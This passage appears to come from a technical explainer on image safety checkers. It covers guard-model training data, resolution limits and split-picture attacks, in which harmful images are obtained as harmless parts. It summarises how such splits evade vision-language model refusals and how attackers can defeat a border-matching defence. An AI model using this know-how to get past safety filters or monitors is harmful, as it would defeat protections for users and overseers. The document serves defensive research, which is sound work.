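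Guard models may have the same weakness with unsafe content, but this is an inference, because none of these tests includes such content. Too few pixels should make a small weapon hard to recognise, just as they do a small word. The size of the effect could differ, since reading text requires finer detail than recognising most shapes.

A guard model also isn't given a question that points it to the right region, so it may do worse on small regions than these tests suggest. But the tested models are from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may do much better.

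### What guard models learn from

To recognise small unsafe regions, a guard model needs training examples of them as well as enough pixels. The table shows how the developers of four guard models obtained their training data. LlavaGuard (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024), SafeVision (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) and ShieldGemma 2 are designed to check pictures, while Llama Guard 3 Vision checks conversations about pictures.

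| Guard model | Starting model | Training examples | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | LLaVA-OneVision | 4,571 | People |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Llama 3.2 Vision | 22,500 requests and 40,034 replies | People or a larger language model |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Gemma 3 | About 30,000 generated and 120,000 real pictures, plus borderline cases | Gemini 2 Flash |
| SafeVision | InternVL2.5 | About 525,000 | A classifier and four vision-language models |

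Two of the selection methods probably remove many pictures with small unsafe regions. To find real pictures for ShieldGemma 2, Google ran a text classifier on the captions of web pictures and kept the pictures with more than a 10% chance of violating a policy. Captions rarely mention small background details, so this step would usually leave out pictures with such details. If one was selected and Gemini 2 Flash missed the detail, the picture would be labelled safe.

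For SafeVision, Xu and colleagues had a classifier search a collection of 400 million web pictures. They then asked four vision-language models whether each picture belonged to its category, and kept only those on which all four agreed that it did. This removes many wrong labels. But if each model recognised a small region half the time, and their errors were independent, only about 6% of pictures with such regions would remain.

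SafeVision's main test set came from the same selection, so the model's 92.0% accuracy on it is weak evidence of how well it handles pictures that other models find difficult. The model also reached 91.3% on 2,863 pictures, most of them AI-generated, that the researchers collected and labelled by hand. This result is better evidence that it works on pictures from other sources.

People labelled LlavaGuard's pictures, and they can notice a small detail if they look carefully, but the dataset is small. Helff and colleagues added examples that pair an unsafe picture with a policy permitting it, and labelled them safe. Qu and colleagues did the same for PerspectiveVision. This doesn't add new examples of small regions.

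### Scores for whole pictures

Xu and colleagues tested several models on UnsafeBench. The true positive rates in the table are calculated from their accuracy, F1 and false positive rates.

| Model | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| SafeVision (8B) | 72% | 16% |
| LlavaGuard (34B) | 51% | 16% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 58% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 7% |
| InternVL2.5 (26B) | 87% | 39% |

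SafeVision flagged many more unsafe pictures than LlavaGuard at about the same false positive rate. It also flagged more unsafe pictures than Llama Guard 3 Vision, with a lower false positive rate. It is unclear how SafeVision compares with GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, because each model had a different balance between misses and false positives.

LlavaGuard's results were very different when Google tested a 7B version with the same written policies as ShieldGemma 2, using about 500 generated pictures for each policy. LlavaGuard flagged 90% to 100% of the unsafe pictures, but its false positive rates, calculated from the published precision and recall, were between 31% and 71%. ShieldGemma 2 flagged 90% to 92%, with false positive rates between 8% and 10%. ShieldGemma 2 had an advantage because the test pictures came from Google's own data pipeline, which also supplied training data. Its F1 score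 for sexual content was 88.6% on Google's own pictures but 64.2% on UnsafeBench pictures that Google had relabelled.

The two sets of results for LlavaGuard show how much a score depends on the policy, the test pictures and the version of the model. A developer therefore can't attribute a difference between scores in two papers to resolution.

A graded score makes fairer comparisons possible, because a tester can set every model to the same false positive rate. Like Hang and colleagues' system, ShieldGemma 2 calculates its score from how strongly the model favours each of two answers, here "Yes" and "No":

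s = (P(Yes)^(1/T) + α) / (P(Yes)^(1/T) + P(No)^(1/T) + 2α)

where P(Yes) and P(No) are the probabilities the model gives the two answers. The developer can set T to make the scores more or less extreme, and α to pull uncertain ones towards 0.5. If T is 1, α is 0 and the two probabilities are 0.3 and 0.6, the score is 0.33.

Google, Chi and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues break their results down by type of harm, task or dataset, which doesn't show how accuracy changes with the size of the unsafe region.

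SafeVision tested one change in resolution, a reduction to 90%. Accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.3%, or about 42 more errors on 2,454 pictures. A 64-pixel-wide object would still be 58 pixels wide, so the test is too mild to show what happens to small regions. A more informative test would reduce the resolution to a half or a quarter and count misses separately by region size.

ShieldGemma 2's developers also say they did not design it to detect harm that arises only from the combination of a picture and the text in it. More pixels can't remove this limitation. Reading the picture in tiles could make a slogan legible, but the model may still not connect it with the photograph behind it.

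### High resolution without training on pictures

Llama Guard 3 Vision shows that tiles alone don't make a good output checker. Despite its four 560-pixel tiles, it does badly when it has to judge pictures without a conversation. *SingGuard* (2026), which introduces a newer guard model, compares F1 scores on six sets of such pictures:

| Guard model | Average F1 | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.470 | 0.188 |
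| SafeGuard-VL-RL | 0.789 | 0.868 |
| LLaVAShield | 0.829 | 1.000 |

SingGuard's average score ranges from 0.903 to 0.914, depending on the size of the model. The largest version, with 8 billion parameters, scored slightly lower than the one with 4 billion.

Llama Guard 3 Vision recognised almost none of a set of weapon pictures as unsafe, with an F1 of 0.0025. Its policy covers requests and replies that help someone commit a crime or make weapons of mass destruction. A photograph of a gun does neither, so poor vision is unlikely to be the main reason for the low score.

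Llama Guard 3 Vision does much better at its intended task, checking replies. On Meta's test set, it flagged 91.6% of harmful replies, with a false positive rate of 1.6%. Given only the user's request and picture, it flagged 62.3% of harmful requests, with a false positive rate of 5.2%. Chi and colleagues explain that a request is often ambiguous. If someone asks how to buy "this" and the picture shows several objects, the model can't determine which one they mean.

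The model also relies mainly on the text of the reply. Chi and colleagues altered pictures to mislead it. Up to 82% of harmful requests passed as safe when the model had only the request, but at most 27% of harmful conversations did when it also had the reply. An image generator's output has no such text.

Its successor, Llama Guard 4, learned from the same data and some additional examples. According to NVIDIA's reference page for the model, *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, most of the additional picture examples contain two to five pictures. This may help the model compare pictures, but *SingGuard* reports F1 scores well below 0.7 for Llama Guard 4 on most picture tests.

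More tokens also don't help if they barely affect the verdict. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard model that writes out its reasoning with ResponseGuard, a smaller one that gives a verdict immediately. ResponseGuard was better at detecting harmful replies and about 150 times faster. But the reasoning model did better on pictures without text, even though it gave the picture almost none of its attention when it reached a verdict.

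Neither model's training changed its vision encoder, so the paper suggests that the encoders may explain the remaining difference. If so, a developer may need to train the encoder as well as add tiles, as Qu and colleagues found with hateful illusions.

Small regions are probably even easier to miss in video, because a guard model that accepts video, such as the one in *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), has to divide its attention among many frames.

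## Pictures split across several outputs

A guard model that reads a large picture in tiles still checks only one picture at a time, so it can't detect prohibited content that a user obtains in several harmless parts. An output checker that classified every individual picture correctly would miss it too.

The parts may be pieces of one scene that fit together at their edges, or complete pictures that tell a story when seen in order. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a 1936 Nazi picture book. One picture shows a prosperous couple with a thin Jewish lawyer. In a later one, the couple is poor and the lawyer is fat and rich. Each scene is fairly ordinary, but together they convey the antisemitic claim that the lawyer got rich by cheating the couple.

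### Where the parts come together

If the user joins the parts inside the product, the provider can check the combined picture. When someone asks the generator to add an object to an earlier picture, the output checker receives the edited version. When someone extends a picture beyond its original borders, the provider has to give the checker the whole canvas, not just the new strip. That canvas can become very wide. Four 1024-pixel squares side by side measure 4096 × 1024 pixels, and a square centre crop would keep only a quarter of the picture.

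Safety checks in editing products don't always consider the picture and the request together. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) tested four editing systems with safe and unsafe pictures, each paired with three kinds of edit request. The systems weighed text and picture unevenly. The picture influenced their decisions most when its content was sexual, and the systems differed notably from one another in most risk categories. The study recorded only whether a system allowed or refused an edit, so it doesn't show whether an output checker would have caught the finished picture.

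A session that produces several separate pictures is an intermediate case. The product doesn't join them, but the provider has them all and can judge them as a group.

If the user joins the parts with ordinary software on their own computer, the provider never receives the joined picture. It has at most a record of the parts its own generator made. A social network could still check the joined picture if the user posts it there.

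### Matching borders and merging the parts

Rashid and Dasu (2026) found in *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* that current vision-language models often fail to refuse a harmful picture when it is split into pieces, although they usually refuse the same picture when it is whole. The study covers pictures that people give to models, so it is an inference that its defences would also work on pictures that models generate.

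One defence tests whether the pieces fit together, merges them if they do, and lets the model judge the merged picture. The software first takes the line of pixels along each edge of each picture. If picture A belongs to the left of picture B, A's right edge should closely match B's left edge. For two edges b and b′ with M pixels each, the difference is

E = √( (1/M) Σ |b[k] − b′[k]|² )

and the edges match if E is below a threshold. Two unrelated pictures with blue skies could pass this test. The software therefore also calculates how much each pixel differs from the previous one along its edge, and compares those changes in the same way. A line or texture that ends at one edge has to continue at the other.

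Suppose A's edge has brightness values of 100, 102, 150 and 151, and B's has 101, 103, 149 and 152. Each pair of values differs by 1, so E is 1. The changes along the edges are 2, 48 and 1 for A and 2, 46 and 3 for B, a difference of about 1.6. If B's edge were a uniform 126 instead, E would be about 25 and the difference in changes would be about 28.

The software links two pictures if they pass both tests with one placed above, below, left or right of the other. If the links connect all the pictures, it merges them. It wrongly classified 3.75% of split pictures as unrelated. With this defence, harmful requests succeeded only slightly more often than with the original, unsplit pictures.

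The test would probably miss more split pictures among generated outputs. Rashid and Dasu cut up finished pictures, so the edges continued from one piece to the next. When a generator makes each part from a separate request, the colours at the edges may not match even if the parts belong together.

It could also link innocent pictures. If two edges are plain white, both differences are 0, so two unrelated logos on white backgrounds look like a perfect match. The number of comparisons adds to the problem. Two pictures can adjoin in four ways, so n pictures require

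2n(n − 1)

comparisons. That is 760 for 20 pictures and 79,600 for 200. If unrelated edges match once in 10,000 comparisons, and the comparisons are independent, a session with 20 pictures has a 7% chance of at least one false link. With 200 pictures, a false link is almost certain. It doesn't block anything by itself, because the checker still has to judge the merged picture, but it adds a reading and another opportunity for a false alarm.

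Rashid and Dasu also showed that someone who knows about the border test can get past it. They therefore tried merging every set of pictures without the test and screening the result with Llama Guard 3 Vision. The table compares this with retraining the model, in this case Llama 4 Scout.

| Defence | Harmful requests that succeeded, ordinary split pictures | Harmful requests that succeeded, pictures made to pass the border test | Harmless inputs wrongly refused | Accuracy on harmless tasks |
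|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 55.7% | 0.84% | 79.7% |
| Merging everything | 17.2% | 6.4% | 8.8% | 33.1% |
| Retraining | 44.5% | 45.0% | 1.4% | 76.8% |

Merging everything was by far the most effective defence, but it more than halved accuracy on harmless tasks. The model mostly failed at tasks that depend on keeping pictures separate, such as finding the differences between two images.

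An image generator's provider could avoid this loss of accuracy by merging copies of the pictures for the checker and still giving the user the separate pictures. The false alarms are more relevant, since merging blocked nearly one in eleven harmless inputs. Merging many outputs would also shrink each one, as in a grid layout.

Rashid and Dasu retrained the model on 1,000 labelled safety examples and added split versions of each picture with the same preferred answer, so no one had to label the new versions. The retrained model was also more robust to some kinds of split that were not in its training data. The developer of a guard model could extend its training data in the same way, although the gain from retraining in this study was much smaller than the gain from merging.

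### The limit on judging outputs separately

Merging helps only if the checker has all the parts and tries the right combination. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that a filter that judges each output separately can't rule out that permitted outputs will combine into something harmful. They wrote about language models, but the argument also applies to pictures.

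Let P be the set of outputs that a filter permits. It passes an output if it belongs to P and otherwise replaces it with something permitted, such as a refusal. A prohibited result w may consist of permitted parts e₁ to eₙ, combined according to a structure S:

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

The filter checks whether each part belongs to P, and every part does. It has no access to S, and if the user requests the parts in separate conversations, it has no access to the other parts either.

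Blocking the parts would make the generator much less useful, because they also have harmless uses. Glukhov and colleagues point out that every text consists of letters, which a language model must be able to write. Similarly, every digital picture consists of small squares, each a single colour, which no checker could reasonably block.

Even if a provider restricted the product to a fixed list of pictures, approving every combination in advance would be impractical, because 1,000 pictures form about 166 million different sets of three.

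The argument assumes that the user knows which permitted requests will produce the parts and how to combine them, which is sometimes a strong assumption. Someone who assembles a picture from coloured squares, for example, must already know every square's colour, so the generator contributes nothing. But a few detailed pieces that need only simple joining could save a user much more work. Glukhov and colleagues therefore say the practical risk has to be assessed case by case. The argument rules out a guarantee of safety, but it doesn't show how often people will succeed.

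Their definition of a filter also leaves out "global" methods that consider several sources of information, such as a user's requests together with the outputs. They expect that users could still get past global methods by combining permitted parts, but their strictest impossibility result, which concerns single outputs, doesn't apply to these methods.

Glukhov and colleagues argue that access controls and user monitoring still reduce the risk, and that computer security often deals with problems that have no complete solution. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) recommends measuring how much a model's answers help someone work out prohibited information, instead of only checking whether each answer is dangerous. It warns that proper defences will make a model less useful to harmless users.

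Some evidence from text filters suggests that judging outputs in context makes a filter hard to defeat. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a filter that evaluates each segment of an answer together with the conversation so far, so it can catch segments that look harmless alone. Testing found only 2 vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, and the one universal attack took 100 hours to discover. An image checker that keeps a record of the session could similarly make split pictures harder, though not impossible, to obtain.

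### Error rates of session checks

Leng and colleagues tested session checks directly on image generation. They wrote requests for 55 hateful stories, each split across two to five pictures meant to look ordinary on their own, in two languages and three visual styles. Five generators from Google and OpenAI completed 4,717 of 4,950 attempts. Human annotators judged between 80.4% and 99.0% of the completed series hateful, depending on the generator. The two lowest rates came from older models that often garbled the Chinese text a story needed, so those rates don't indicate better safeguards.

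The researchers then tested various checkers on 969 hateful series and 990 harmless ones. The harmless series had similar characters and settings but told an innocent story, so a checker couldn't tell them apart by subject alone. In the table, "stacked" means the checker received the series as one tall picture, and "separate" means it received the individual pictures together. Gemini is Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a general vision-language model.

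| Checker | Input | Hateful series flagged | Harmless series flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | Stacked | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenAI's moderation model | Stacked | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q16 | Stacked | 34.9% | 8.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Separate | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini | Stacked | 66.7% | 3.1% |
| Gemini | Separate | 67.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemini, describing the pictures first | Stacked | 80.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemini, describing the pictures first | Separate | 76.6% | 0.0% |
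| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, retrained | Separate | 78.9% | 5.9% |

The specialised checkers missed most of the hateful series even though they were given all the pictures. The format may partly explain Q16's misses. If Q16 used CLIP's usual centre crop, the crop would have kept only the middle picture from a stack of three square ones. But Llama Guard 4 received the pictures separately and still flagged almost none of the series, so giving a checker all the pictures is not enough if it doesn't connect them.

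Asking Gemini to describe the story before judging it raised its true positive rate on stacked pictures by 13.5 percentage points and reduced false alarms. The description makes the connection between the pictures explicit. Retraining Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 400 picture series raised its true positive rate from 25.9% to 78.9%, though the test included new versions of some stories from the training set.

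A provider can also check the session before each new picture. Leng and colleagues gave Gemini all the user's requests so far and stopped the session if it found hateful intent. This caught 97.3% of hateful stories and wrongly stopped 1.82% of harmless ones. When the user supplied the first picture and Gemini received it along with the requests, the rates were 92.6% and 0.0%. Requests are probably easier to judge than finished pictures because they identify the characters and include their dialogue. A social network that receives only the pictures doesn't have this information.

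The false positive rates are uncertain. The 1.82% rate is 2 of 110 harmless stories, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 6.4%. Those 110 are 55 stories, each in two languages, and the larger picture test uses the same stories, so it contains far fewer than 990 independent examples.

Longer sessions could also cause more false alarms, because the monitor judges every new request. If the 1.82% came from three independent judgments per story, each judgment would be wrong about 0.6% of the time, and a harmless session with 50 requests would have a 26% chance of a false alarm. The real figure may be much lower, since successive judgments share most of their input and the harmless stories deliberately resembled hateful ones. The tests included no sessions this long.

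*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on longer conversations, but with text-based AI agents instead of image generators. In one part of the benchmark, the user divides a harmful task into 3 to 13 requests that look harmless. With a false positive rate of at most 10%, a monitor given only the agent's latest message caught 78.4% of these tasks, while one given the whole conversation so far caught 95.6%.

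However, the second monitor usually raised the alarm at the wrong time. At best, its first alarm came after the agent's first harmful step and before the task was complete in 16.6% of cases, and most of the others were too early. A monitor that picked out relevant passages and judged only those raised its first alarm within that window in 49.5% of cases. For split pictures, an early alarm could block a harmless part on weak evidence, and a late one is no use because the user already has all the parts.

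All the conversations came from one language model, which also simulated the agent's tools, so real users may behave differently.

### Stored history, privacy and false links

Session checks require the provider to keep a history. Leng and colleagues recommend storing the user's requests in order and judging their combined meaning before generating each new picture. The stored text takes up little space but can reveal a lot about a person.

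A provider could check whether two pictures' borders match by storing only the edges, which in a 1024 × 1024 picture contain about 4,100 pixels, or 0.4% of the total. If two edges matched, the provider would still need the complete pictures to merge and judge them. Short written descriptions would be enough to recognise many stories told across several pictures, but not to reconstruct a scene from its pieces.

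A provider that keeps the history for longer can detect more combinations, but it also holds more private material. It has to link a user's conversations to find parts requested in separate ones. Finding parts requested from different accounts is more intrusive, because the provider has to work out which accounts belong together. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and treat its false alarms as an ethical problem.

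One of their tests shows how such false alarms can arise. They cut harmful conversations short and had the agent refuse the harmful request. When the refusal came at the first harmful step, most of the language models they tested as monitors still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations. A check for split pictures could make a similar mistake if it counted blocked pictures as parts the user already had.

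A longer history also contains more unrelated pictures. A designer might make a portrait for one client and a picture of an animal for another. If a checker judges the two together, it may find a hateful comparison that nobody intended. The same can happen when several people share an account.

As with single pictures, most alarms will be false if misuse is rare. If one session in 1,000 involves misuse, the monitor that read whole conversations, with a false positive rate of 10%, would flag about 104 innocent sessions for every correct alarm. The monitor for hateful stories, with a rate of 1.82%, would flag about 19. A provider could limit the harm by using an alarm only to start a closer check of the pictures involved. Deleting the history after a short time could also limit the harm, but the provider would then miss parts that a user collects slowly.
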